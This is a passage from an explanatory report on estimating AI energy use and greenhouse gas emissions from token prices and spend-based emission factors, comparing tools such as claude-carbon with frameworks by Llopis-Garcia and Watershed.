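Cache prices also cover more than computation. Anthropic charges $6.25 per million tokens to store text in Opus 4.5's cache for five minutes and $10 to store it for an hour. The model processes the text once in both cases. The extra $3.75 presumably pays for keeping the text in memory longer, but Couch's method would count it as electricity.

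### Discounts, price cuts and new models

Anthropic charges half price for batch processing, which uses the same model but makes customers wait longer for results. Running these jobs at quiet times or in larger groups may save some electricity, but there is no reason to expect the saving to be exactly half. Price can also depend on where the processing happens. A version of Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* lists batch input at $1.65 per million tokens for one model when processing stays in the United States, while Sonnet 4.5's global batch price is $1.50.

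The energy used per token can also change while the price an API customer pays stays the same. Uptime Institute (2026), which advises data-centre operators, notes that the same AI cluster may deliver very different amounts of output depending on how its operator configures and uses it. Llopis-Garcia's energy values are for the most efficient tested setup that still gives each user at least 20 tokens per second. The average across all tested setups that meet this minimum speed is 2.1 to 2.9 times as much energy per token, depending on the size of the model.

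A lower price doesn't necessarily mean that a query uses less electricity. In a forum discussion called *We did the math on AI's energy footprint*, a commenter argues that energy use should be falling because energy is a component of the price, and the price of an equivalent query is falling rapidly. The conclusion may well be true, since chips and software have improved. But if electricity is 1% of the price, a company can halve the price by accepting a lower profit or paying less for chips, and still use as much electricity as before.

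A profitable price sets an upper limit on energy, because the electricity can't cost more than the customer pays. Opus 4.5 input costs $5 per million tokens, so with electricity at $0.10 per kWh, the limit is 50 kWh per million tokens, or 128 times Couch's value. If Anthropic cut the price by 90%, the limit would still be 13 times his value, so we could infer almost nothing about energy from the cut. For the same reason, Llopis-Garcia tells companies estimating past emissions from their spending to adjust first for the fall in token prices.

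Prices can rise as well. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 at twice the token price of its predecessor, and Anthropic later priced Claude Fable 5 at $10 for input and $50 for output, exactly double Opus 4.8, according to *Fable 5 Just Dropped. And yes, the CHR went up again*. Fable is in a more capable class than Opus and may be a larger model that uses more electricity. But customers will also pay more for better answers, whatever they cost to produce, so we can't tell from the price how much of the increase reflects energy. The exact doubling also suggests that Anthropic didn't calculate the price from measured electricity use.

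### Price tiers as a stand-in for model size

Developers rarely publish the sizes of closed models, so researchers often infer them from the product range. Where the size is unknown, Llopis-Garcia puts models sold as "mini", "flash" or "haiku" in a small class, standard models such as Sonnet in a middle class, and top models such as Opus in a frontier class. He then assigns each class the average energy use of open models of similar size.

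| Class | Chip energy per output token | Energy relative to small | Claude 4.5 price relative to Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.13 joules | 1 | 1 |
| Middle | 0.43 joules | 3.3 | 3 |
| Frontier | 1.60 joules | 12 | 5 |

From small to middle models, energy per token and price rise by about the same factor, but from middle to frontier models, energy rises by a factor of 3.7 and price by only 1.7. The frontier average comes from three models, and the most efficient of them uses about as much energy per token as the least efficient middle model. On this evidence, an Opus could use anywhere from the same amount of energy per token as a Sonnet to nine times as much.

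Model names can also be a poor guide to size. Three models released in 2026 under small-model names have disclosed sizes of at least 200 billion parameters, which puts them in the frontier class. Llopis-Garcia classifies models by their disclosed size when there is one. Classifying these three by name would have lowered their energy estimates by a factor of 12. For closed models, he sensibly recommends also reporting the results for the neighbouring classes.

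Energy estimates based on prices can't show that prices track energy, though they can later be mistaken for evidence that they do. Know Your Compute's *Claude Opus 4 Environmental Impact* gives 5.5 Wh per query, about twice the website's figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, based on "API pricing differentials and model scale". Its page on a smaller model, *Claude 3.5 Haiku Environmental Impact*, gives 0.55 Wh because Haiku's price is about a fifth of Sonnet's.

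### The claude-carbon coefficients

Gaëtan Wittebolle's free tool claude-carbon shows Claude Code users an estimate of their emissions as they work. Its values for Sonnet's energy use per token come from estimates by Jegham and colleagues, who worked back from the speed of the API. According to Ecosyste.ms' *claude-carbon* (2026), a directory page that reproduces the tool's documentation, the values for the other models are multiples of Sonnet's, with Haiku at half, Opus at twice and Fable at four times.

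The documentation justifies the multiple for Opus on the grounds that it matches Anthropic's price ratio and the ratio of parameter counts in EcoLogits. But neither ratio measures energy use, and EcoLogits has to estimate the parameter counts of closed models. The documentation gives a range of two to five for the multiple.

Wittebolle uses prices for only some estimates. The current values imply that an output token uses 21 times as much energy as an input token, although its price is only five times as high. They put a cached token's energy use at 8% of an input token's.

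These values have changed a good deal. Wittebolle told Lucks (2026), in *Reducing Energy Consumption With Vibe Coding*, that the Sonnet values had been "measured directly", but the current documentation correctly calls them estimates. The earlier documentation, in Wittebolle's *claude-carbon*, left out cached tokens because they "consume negligible energy". Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of claude-carbon* lists the revision under version 1.1.1. The table converts both sets of Opus values from carbon to electricity at the tool's 287 grams per kWh and applies them to the earlier chat message and agent step.

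| | Earlier claude-carbon | Current claude-carbon | Couch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncached input, per million tokens | 1,740 Wh | 270 Wh | 390 Wh |
| Cached input, per million tokens | 0 | 22 Wh | 39 Wh |
| Output, per million tokens | 10,500 Wh | 5,800 Wh | 1,950 Wh |
| Chat message | 4.0 Wh | 1.9 Wh | 0.8 Wh |
| Agent step | 5.5 Wh | 5.8 Wh | 7.1 Wh |

The revision more than halved the estimate for the chat message, though the model had not changed. For the agent step, the old and new totals are almost the same, but only by coincidence. The earlier values assigned no energy to the cache, while the current ones assign it 58% of the total. Similar totals are therefore weak evidence that either method divides the energy correctly. The totals would differ more for an agent with longer answers or a shorter history.

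Hausfather used claude-carbon values of about 0.3 joules per token for Haiku and 2 joules for Opus, which The Climate Brink says were inferred from prices. These don't look like Wittebolle's numbers. They may instead come from a separate tool, also called Claude Carbon, which *What's Your AI Footprint?* describes. That tool's author uses 12.7 million tokens a day and calculates that a million such users would need 1.6 TWh a year. This works out at about 1.2 joules per token, which is between Hausfather's values for Haiku and Opus.

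### A forecast that fell seventyfold

*AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates how much electricity AI would need to do a large share of the world's work. It goes from tokens to money and from money to energy:

*energy = tokens × price per token × serving cost per dollar of revenue × electricity share ÷ electricity price*

The original version assumed about 140 million tokens for a human working day, at $5 per million. A reader, Mo Putera, then pointed to SemiAnalysis data on real work with Opus 4.7, in which eight hours of analyst work used roughly $7 to $30 of tokens. The average price was about $1 per million because most of the tokens were cached. The author changed the central assumptions to around 10 million tokens at $1 per million, which lowered the estimated cost of a working day from $700 to $10.

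If serving costs 60 cents per dollar charged, electricity makes up 12% of that cost, and electricity is priced at $0.06 per kWh, the estimate falls from 840 to 12 kWh per working day. The model's central values are slightly higher, at 12 million tokens per working day and $1.40 per million tokens. For work equivalent to a billion people, they give about 5,000 TWh a year, or around 15% of the world's electricity use. The original assumptions would have given about 210,000 TWh, more than six times the world's total.

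The two revisions aren't independent, because Putera got the token count by dividing SemiAnalysis' dollars by the price per token, and the formula then multiplies that count by the price. The evidence is in dollars per working day, so the formula could have started with that figure.

The later steps probably still overestimate electricity use. An electricity share of 12% at $0.06 per kWh means 2 kWh per dollar of computing, compared with 0.5 to 0.83 kWh in the previous section. Crooked Timber's *AI Electricity use* (2026) assumes even more electricity per dollar, with electricity making up 25% of OpenAI's roughly $8 billion cost of answering queries, at $0.10 per kWh. That comes to 20 TWh a year, or an average of 2.3 gigawatts, more than all the computing power OpenAI had at the end of 2025, including for research.

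Profit margins are another source of error. The forum post cites a Reuters report that DeepSeek's daily computing cost was $87,000 against theoretical revenue of $562,000, or 15 cents per dollar of revenue. Epoch AI estimated 67 cents for OpenAI. The table converts these costs, and the SemiAnalysis estimate for a fully used Claude Max plan, to electricity at 0.83 kWh per dollar of computing.

| Basis | What the dollar measures | Electricity per dollar |
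|---|---|---|
| Couch's log and You's check | Tokens at Anthropic's list prices | 75 Wh |
| DeepSeek's reported costs | Theoretical sales at its own prices | 130 Wh |
| Claude Max, from SemiAnalysis | Tokens at Anthropic's list prices | 210 Wh |
| OpenAI in 2025 | Actual revenue | 560 Wh |
| Effective Altruism Forum forecast | Revenue from tokens | 1,200 Wh |

The highest value is 16 times the lowest. Part of the spread is real, because OpenAI's revenue also has to cover free users, while a dollar at list price pays only for the customer's own tokens. The two values based on Anthropic's list prices still differ by a factor of almost three. Couch's value would mean that computing costs Anthropic only 9 cents per dollar of list price. This is possible, but low enough to suggest that his energy values are more likely too low than too high for the models he used.

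### Where prices still help

Within one company's current price list, a cheaper model probably uses less energy per token. Haiku 4.5 costs a fifth as much as Opus 4.5. Its energy use is a quarter of Opus's according to Wittebolle's current values, and a twelfth according to Llopis-Garcia's classes. A subscriber can be fairly confident that sending simple tasks to Haiku saves electricity, but can't tell how much. Comparing prices between companies is less reliable because their margins differ.

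Prices are also useful for checking token counts. Couch calculated the cost of a month's use from his log and got $480.64, within a dollar of the total from ccusage, a separate program. If he had counted repeated log entries twice, the totals would probably have differed. But the check can't detect an error in the energy per token.

Finally, a price can show that an energy estimate is far too high. Anthropic charges $5 per million input tokens for Opus 4.5. If it spent all of that on computing, at 0.83 kWh per dollar, it would use about 4 kWh. A higher estimate would imply that Anthropic sells those tokens at a loss, or that its computing uses an unusually large amount of electricity per dollar.

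## Emission factors per unit of money spent on AI

Companies that report their greenhouse gas emissions often have to estimate some of them from invoices. They multiply what they spent on a service by a spend-based factor, which is the average emissions per unit of money in the supplier's sector. For a €20 chatbot subscription, this gives about 28 kg of carbon dioxide equivalent (CO2e, which combines all greenhouse gases according to their warming effect) a year. A company can use this figure as a placeholder in its accounts, but it is very weak evidence of how much electricity the subscriber used.

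### Where a subscription goes in the accounts

The Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a widely used set of rules for corporate emissions, sorts them into three scopes. Scope 1 covers what a company emits directly, such as by burning gas for heating. Scope 2 covers the electricity it buys, and Scope 3 covers the rest of its value chain, including its suppliers. The electricity behind a chatbot usually counts in Scope 2 for whoever runs the data centre, and in Scope 3, Category 1 (purchased goods and services) for an employer that pays for subscriptions.

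Under the Protocol, companies should use good physical data for purchased services where they exist and may use a less precise method where they don't, according to *Accounting for AI Inference in Corporate GHG Inventories* (Llopis, 2026). A company that has only invoices may therefore estimate emissions from its spending. The source is the first version of the paper, a June 2026 preprint that Llopis-Garcia later expanded. The Protocol's organisers are merging its standards into one, which they expect to publish in late 2028, but no published draft covers AI services yet.

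### How input-output tables produce a factor

Input-output tables record how much each sector of an economy buys from every other sector. Researchers add each sector's direct emissions and then trace the purchases back through the supply chain:

*a sector's factor = its direct emissions per euro of sales + the sum, over all supplying sectors, of euros spent there per euro of sales × that sector's factor*

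Suppose computer companies directly emit 0.01 kg per euro of sales. For each euro of sales, they also spend 2 cents on electricity at 2 kg per euro, 10 cents on equipment at 0.4 kg per euro, and 10 cents on services from other computer companies. The direct emissions, electricity and equipment add up to 0.09 kg. The services have the same emission factor we are trying to find, so that factor equals 0.09 kg plus a tenth of itself, or 0.10 kg per euro. Electricity bought by computer companies, including those supplying the services, accounts for only 44% of this total.

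Real tables contain thousands of such equations. In matrix notation, the solution is f = e(I − A)⁻¹, where e lists direct emissions per euro, A lists purchases per euro of sales, and I is the identity matrix.

EXIOBASE, the database that Llopis-Garcia uses, covers 44 countries and 163 sectors. Its 2019 emission factors for "computer and related services" are 0.1181 kg per euro in Austria and 0.1333 kg per euro in Germany. He applies the Austrian factor to American suppliers only because he couldn't obtain a verified American one.

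### The usual calculation

Yeardley, of the consultancy Tunley Environmental, works through an example in the magazine of the accountancy body ACCA. A company spends £10,000 a year on an AI service, and the factor is 0.1177 kg per pound:

*£10,000 × 0.1177 kg per pound = 1,177 kg CO2e*

Yeardley also estimates that an ordinary Claude query emits 0.2 to 0.4 grams. At that rate, 1,177 kg corresponds to 2.9 to 5.9 million queries. The £10,000 would pay for about 42 subscriptions at £20 a month for a year, so each subscriber would have to send roughly 6,000 to 12,000 queries a month to reach the spend-based total.

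The article compares this with estimates based on the company-wide emissions that Microsoft and Google report. The same £10,000 then gives 627 kg for Copilot and 513 kg for Gemini. Anthropic doesn't publish comparable data, so a Claude customer has to use the sector average, which makes Claude look about twice as polluting as its rivals, although nobody has measured such a difference. The company averages aren't specific to AI either, because Microsoft and Google sell many other things.

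### Why the carbon can't become kilowatt-hours

A €20 monthly subscription costs €240 a year, which at 0.1181 kg CO2e per euro gives 28 kg CO2e. If all of that came from electricity on the average American grid, which emits 0.341 kg per kWh, the subscriber would use 83 kWh a year, or 6.9 kWh a month. That is about ten times the electricity used in the regular chat month of 900 messages.

The factor covers emissions from everything that computer companies and their suppliers do, including building offices and making hardware. Dividing it by the grid's carbon intensity treats all of these emissions as if they came from generating electricity for a data centre. The result counts emissions from a consultant's flight, for example, as kilowatt-hours of computing.

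The choice of grid is also arbitrary. The same 28 kg converts to 59 kWh at the world average of 0.483 kg per kWh, but to about 740 kWh on Sweden's very clean grid. Even the electricity that the factor does include comes from many grids, such as those that supply chip factories.

The sector is also a poor match for chatbot subscriptions. It includes software development and IT consulting, where most of the money pays for people's work. The data are from 2019, three years before ChatGPT, so the factor doesn't reflect the cost of running large language models.

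The 6.9 kWh a month falls within the 5.7 to 9.4 kWh estimated from OpenAI's computing costs for a $20 fee, but this is a coincidence, since one calculation uses the average emissions of an old and much broader sector and the other uses one company's spending on inference. Small changes would also move the figure out of that range. If the €20 includes 20% sales tax, which companies should remove, and the remainder is converted to 2019 prices, the result falls to 4.7 kWh a month.

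### Comparing spending with tokens

Llopis-Garcia applied both methods to the same purchase of API tokens to see how far their results differ. He used the standard chat exchange described earlier, without reasoning, and OpenAI's list prices. Because the emissions data are from 2019, he multiplied the spending by 0.8140 to adjust for euro-area inflation between 2019 and 2025. For the physical estimate, he counted the electricity used to serve the tokens, plus shares of server manufacture, data-centre construction and the final training run.

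His factors and the list prices imply these amounts for 1,000 exchanges:

| Model and grid | Price | CO2e from spending | CO2e from tokens | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, world average | $0.31 | 26 g | 15.8 g | 1.7 |
| GPT-4o, world average | $5.14 | 438 g | 53.2 g | 8.2 |
| GPT-4o, eastern United States | $5.14 | 438 g | 35.5 g | 12.3 |

He reports that this range runs from 1.7 to 12.3. Without the price adjustment, it would run from 2.0 to 15.1. Most of the spread comes from the price list, because GPT-4o costs 17 times as much as GPT-4o mini for the same exchange, but he estimates that it emits only 3.4 times as much. A cleaner grid raises the ratios because the tokens cause fewer emissions while the price stays the same. In Sweden, the ratios are 10.7 for GPT-4o mini and 46.7 for GPT-4o.

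Llopis-Garcia points out that the two methods count different things, so these ratios don't measure the error in the spend-based figure. His physical estimate may also be too low. Published energy figures that could describe a mid-sized model such as GPT-4o are 2.4 to 7.2 times his. If emissions were higher by the same factor, the ratio of 12.3 would fall to between 1.7 and 5.1. For GPT-4o mini, using the average of all suitable server setups instead of the most efficient one would roughly double his physical estimate, and the spend-based figure would then slightly understate emissions.

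The price adjustment is debatable as well. He uses a general consumer price index, which rose by 23% from 2019 to 2025, but the price of AI tokens has fallen steeply. A euro in 2025 buys far more text from a language model than it did even two years earlier.

### Where "10 to 40 times" came from

The abstract of the paper's first version says that spending-based estimates overstate AI emissions by 10 to 40 times. But that version never estimates the emissions of one purchase from both its price and its token count. For its example firm, it gives no price for the API tokens and no token count for the software subscription.

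The first version's factors, applied to the later comparison with no price adjustment, give a ratio of about 10 for GPT-4o in the eastern United States, or 28 with that version's lower estimate for newer chips. They give only 2.4 for GPT-4o mini. A range of 10 to 40 was therefore reasonable for GPT-4o and more expensive models but not for cheap ones. The bottom of the range fell mainly because Llopis-Garcia included a cheap model.

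He also rebuilt the physical estimate. The new version adds the rest of the server, idle machines, hardware manufacture, construction and training, which all raise the estimate. It also counts an input token as 0.30 of an output token instead of counting them equally, which lowers it. For GPT-4o, the change in token weighting has the larger effect, so the ratio before price adjustment rose from about 10 to 15. For a chat exchange with a frontier model, the physical estimate roughly doubled, which narrows the gap for the most expensive models.

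He also changed his advice to companies. In the first version he told them to report the spend-based figure as an upper bound, but in the current one he says it is never an upper bound.

### How unused seats widen the gap

The gap can be much wider for chatbot accounts because of their flat fees. Llopis-Garcia describes a hypothetical firm of 200 people whose measurable AI use emits 8.5 kg CO2e a year, with 5.4 kg from 120 million API tokens and 3.1 kg from ChatGPT Enterprise. Fifty employees have active ChatGPT accounts, so each account emits about 0.06 kg a year.

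The firm's API tokens cost €465, for which the spend-based method gives 44.7 kg, or 8.3 times the physical estimate. Llopis-Garcia doesn't give a price for the ChatGPT accounts. If each cost €20 a month, the spend-based figure would be 23 kg per account after the price adjustment.

| Messages per account a month | CO2e from tokens, a year | CO2e from spending, a year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30, his default | 0.06 kg | 23 kg | 370 |
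| 325, heavy use | 0.68 kg | 23 kg | 34 |
| 2,000, the number in the first version | 4.2 kg | 23 kg | 5.5 |

The two methods would agree at about 11,000 messages a month. The default of 30 is probably too low for a chatbot, so the 370-fold difference is an extreme case. But a company that buys accounts for everyone may well have many that nobody opens, and the spend-based method still gives 23 kg for each of them.

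The physical estimate also changed greatly between versions. In the first version, the same 50 accounts sent 2,000 messages each per month and emitted 21 kg a year, or 0.0175 grams per message. The current version gives 0.17 grams, about ten times as much. It assumes longer messages, some reasoning, a larger model for part of the year and a dirtier grid, and it counts more equipment.

The firm also spends €8,000 a year on Notion, a note-taking and project-management tool that includes AI features. The spend-based method gives 769 kg of emissions for this subscription, 90 times the total for all the firm's measured AI use. The price covers the whole application, and Notion doesn't sell the AI separately on this plan, so Llopis-Garcia declines to estimate the AI's share. The first version, which left out the price adjustment, counted the whole subscription under the firm's "AI services" emissions,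 where it made up 97% of the 971 kg total.

### When spending gives too low a figure

Spend-based factors have the advantage that every company has invoices, auditors can check them, and one method works for all suppliers. A sector-wide factor also includes research, offices and other overheads that token-based estimates leave out. The method may be good enough for a company that wants a rough figure for its entire supply chain, if AI is a small part of it.

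An emission factor per dollar underestimates emissions from users who run a lot of computing on a cheap plan, the opposite of its error for unused accounts. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use*, Watershed's accounting framework, uses a default factor of 0.134 kg per 2023 dollar, the American average for data processing and hosting. This gives 2.7 kg a month for a $20 subscription. The table compares this with the emissions from the electricity used in the four example months, at the American average of 0.341 kg per kWh.

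| Month | Electricity | CO2e from that electricity | CO2e from $20 of spending | Spending relative to electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 0.009 kWh | 0.003 kg | 2.7 kg | 870 times |
| Regular | 0.66 kWh | 0.23 kg | 2.7 kg | 12 times |
| Heavy chat | 5.1 kWh | 1.7 kg | 2.7 kg | 1.5 times |
| Coding agent | 90 kWh | 31 kg | 2.7 kg | 0.09 times |

The spending-based and electricity-based estimates agree at about 8 kWh a month. Above that, the spending-based estimate is too low to cover even the emissions from electricity. On the earlier estimate, a $200 Claude plan used to its limit could take around 1,700 kWh a month. That electricity would emit 580 kg, while the estimate based on $200 of spending is 27 kg.

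The factor may also be too low for an AI company as a whole. In 2025 OpenAI's inference used roughly 0.56 kWh per dollar of revenue, which at 0.341 kg per kWh comes to 0.19 kg per dollar. That exceeds the sector average of 0.134 kg, even without counting research, staff or hardware. For tokens at Anthropic's list prices, the factor would be too high, since Couch's estimate of about 75 Wh per dollar gives only 0.026 kg, a fifth of the sector average.

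Watershed likewise warns that these factors can be wrong by several times in either direction, for example if a provider subsidises its customers or runs on a carbon-intensive grid. The input-output tables behind them are often two to five years old. If token prices halve, a company can buy twice as many tokens on the same budget, but its spend-based emissions estimate won't change. A company that negotiates a discount will report lower emissions for the same use.

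Watershed considers building an AI-specific factor from modelled energy use and the prices of leading models. Such a factor would be better than an average that includes web hosting, but it would still give the same result for two models or regions that differ greatly in emissions per dollar.

### Moving from invoices to tokens

Watershed's framework has three tiers, and a company should use the best one its data allow for each service. The Spend Tier uses invoices and the sector factor. The Activity Tier multiplies token counts by default energy values, then by the carbon intensity of the grid. The Provider Tier uses emissions per token published by the AI company itself.

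*Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* compares the tiers using a hypothetical financial company that spends $100,000 a year on API access to a leading model. The company uses 13.2 billion input tokens and 4.4 billion output tokens.

| Tier | Customer data it needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spend | Annual spending | 13.4 tonnes |
| Activity, simplified | Total tokens | 9.1 tonnes |
| Activity, detailed | Input and output tokens, model family, serving region | 5.4 tonnes |
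| Provider | The same, plus the provider's emissions per token | 4.5 tonnes |

(The last two results fall to 3.7 and 3.2 tonnes if the company counts its provider's contracts for clean electricity.)

The detailed calculation implies about 12,250 kWh of electricity. Dividing the Spend Tier's 13.4 tonnes by the American grid's average emissions per kWh gives 39,300 kWh, more than three times as much.

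The Activity and Provider results are close, but this doesn't show that either is accurate, because both start from Google's median for a Gemini prompt. The example's prices are closer to Claude Sonnet's. Llopis-Garcia's factors give very different results for the same tokens, about 0.5 tonnes for a mid-sized model and 2.0 tonnes for a frontier one. The Spend Tier's result is therefore 2.5 times one physical estimate and 25 times another. Using token counts removes the effect of prices and discounts, but the energy per token remains uncertain.

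Whether a company can leave the Spend Tier depends on how it buys AI:

| How the company buys AI | What it can usually see |
|---|---|
| API from the model's developer | Tokens, cached tokens and model, but little about the region |
| API through a cloud company | Tokens and the serving region |
| Coding tools | Tokens from some suppliers only |
| Chat assistants | Often only credits or numbers of interactions |
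| Models on its own servers | Whatever it chooses to record |

API customers can usually switch from spending to token counts straight away. For chat assistants, companies can use the total number of messages instead if the administrator can export it. Where the supplier charges a flat fee and shares little usage data, Watershed accepts that reconstructing token counts may not be worth the effort. It suggests that companies start with their one or two largest AI suppliers, which may account for most of the total.

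A company that switches methods for a supplier should remove that supplier's invoices from the spend-based total to avoid double counting. It may also have to recalculate earlier years. In the example above, moving from spending to detailed token counts would cut reported emissions by 60% even if use of the model didn't fall.

No major AI provider offered certified carbon figures to its customers as a standard feature in May 2026, according to the first version of Llopis-Garcia's paper. Under the paper's framework, providers would first disclose the model family, the energy used per 1,000 tokens, the emissions per million tokens and the region that served the customer.
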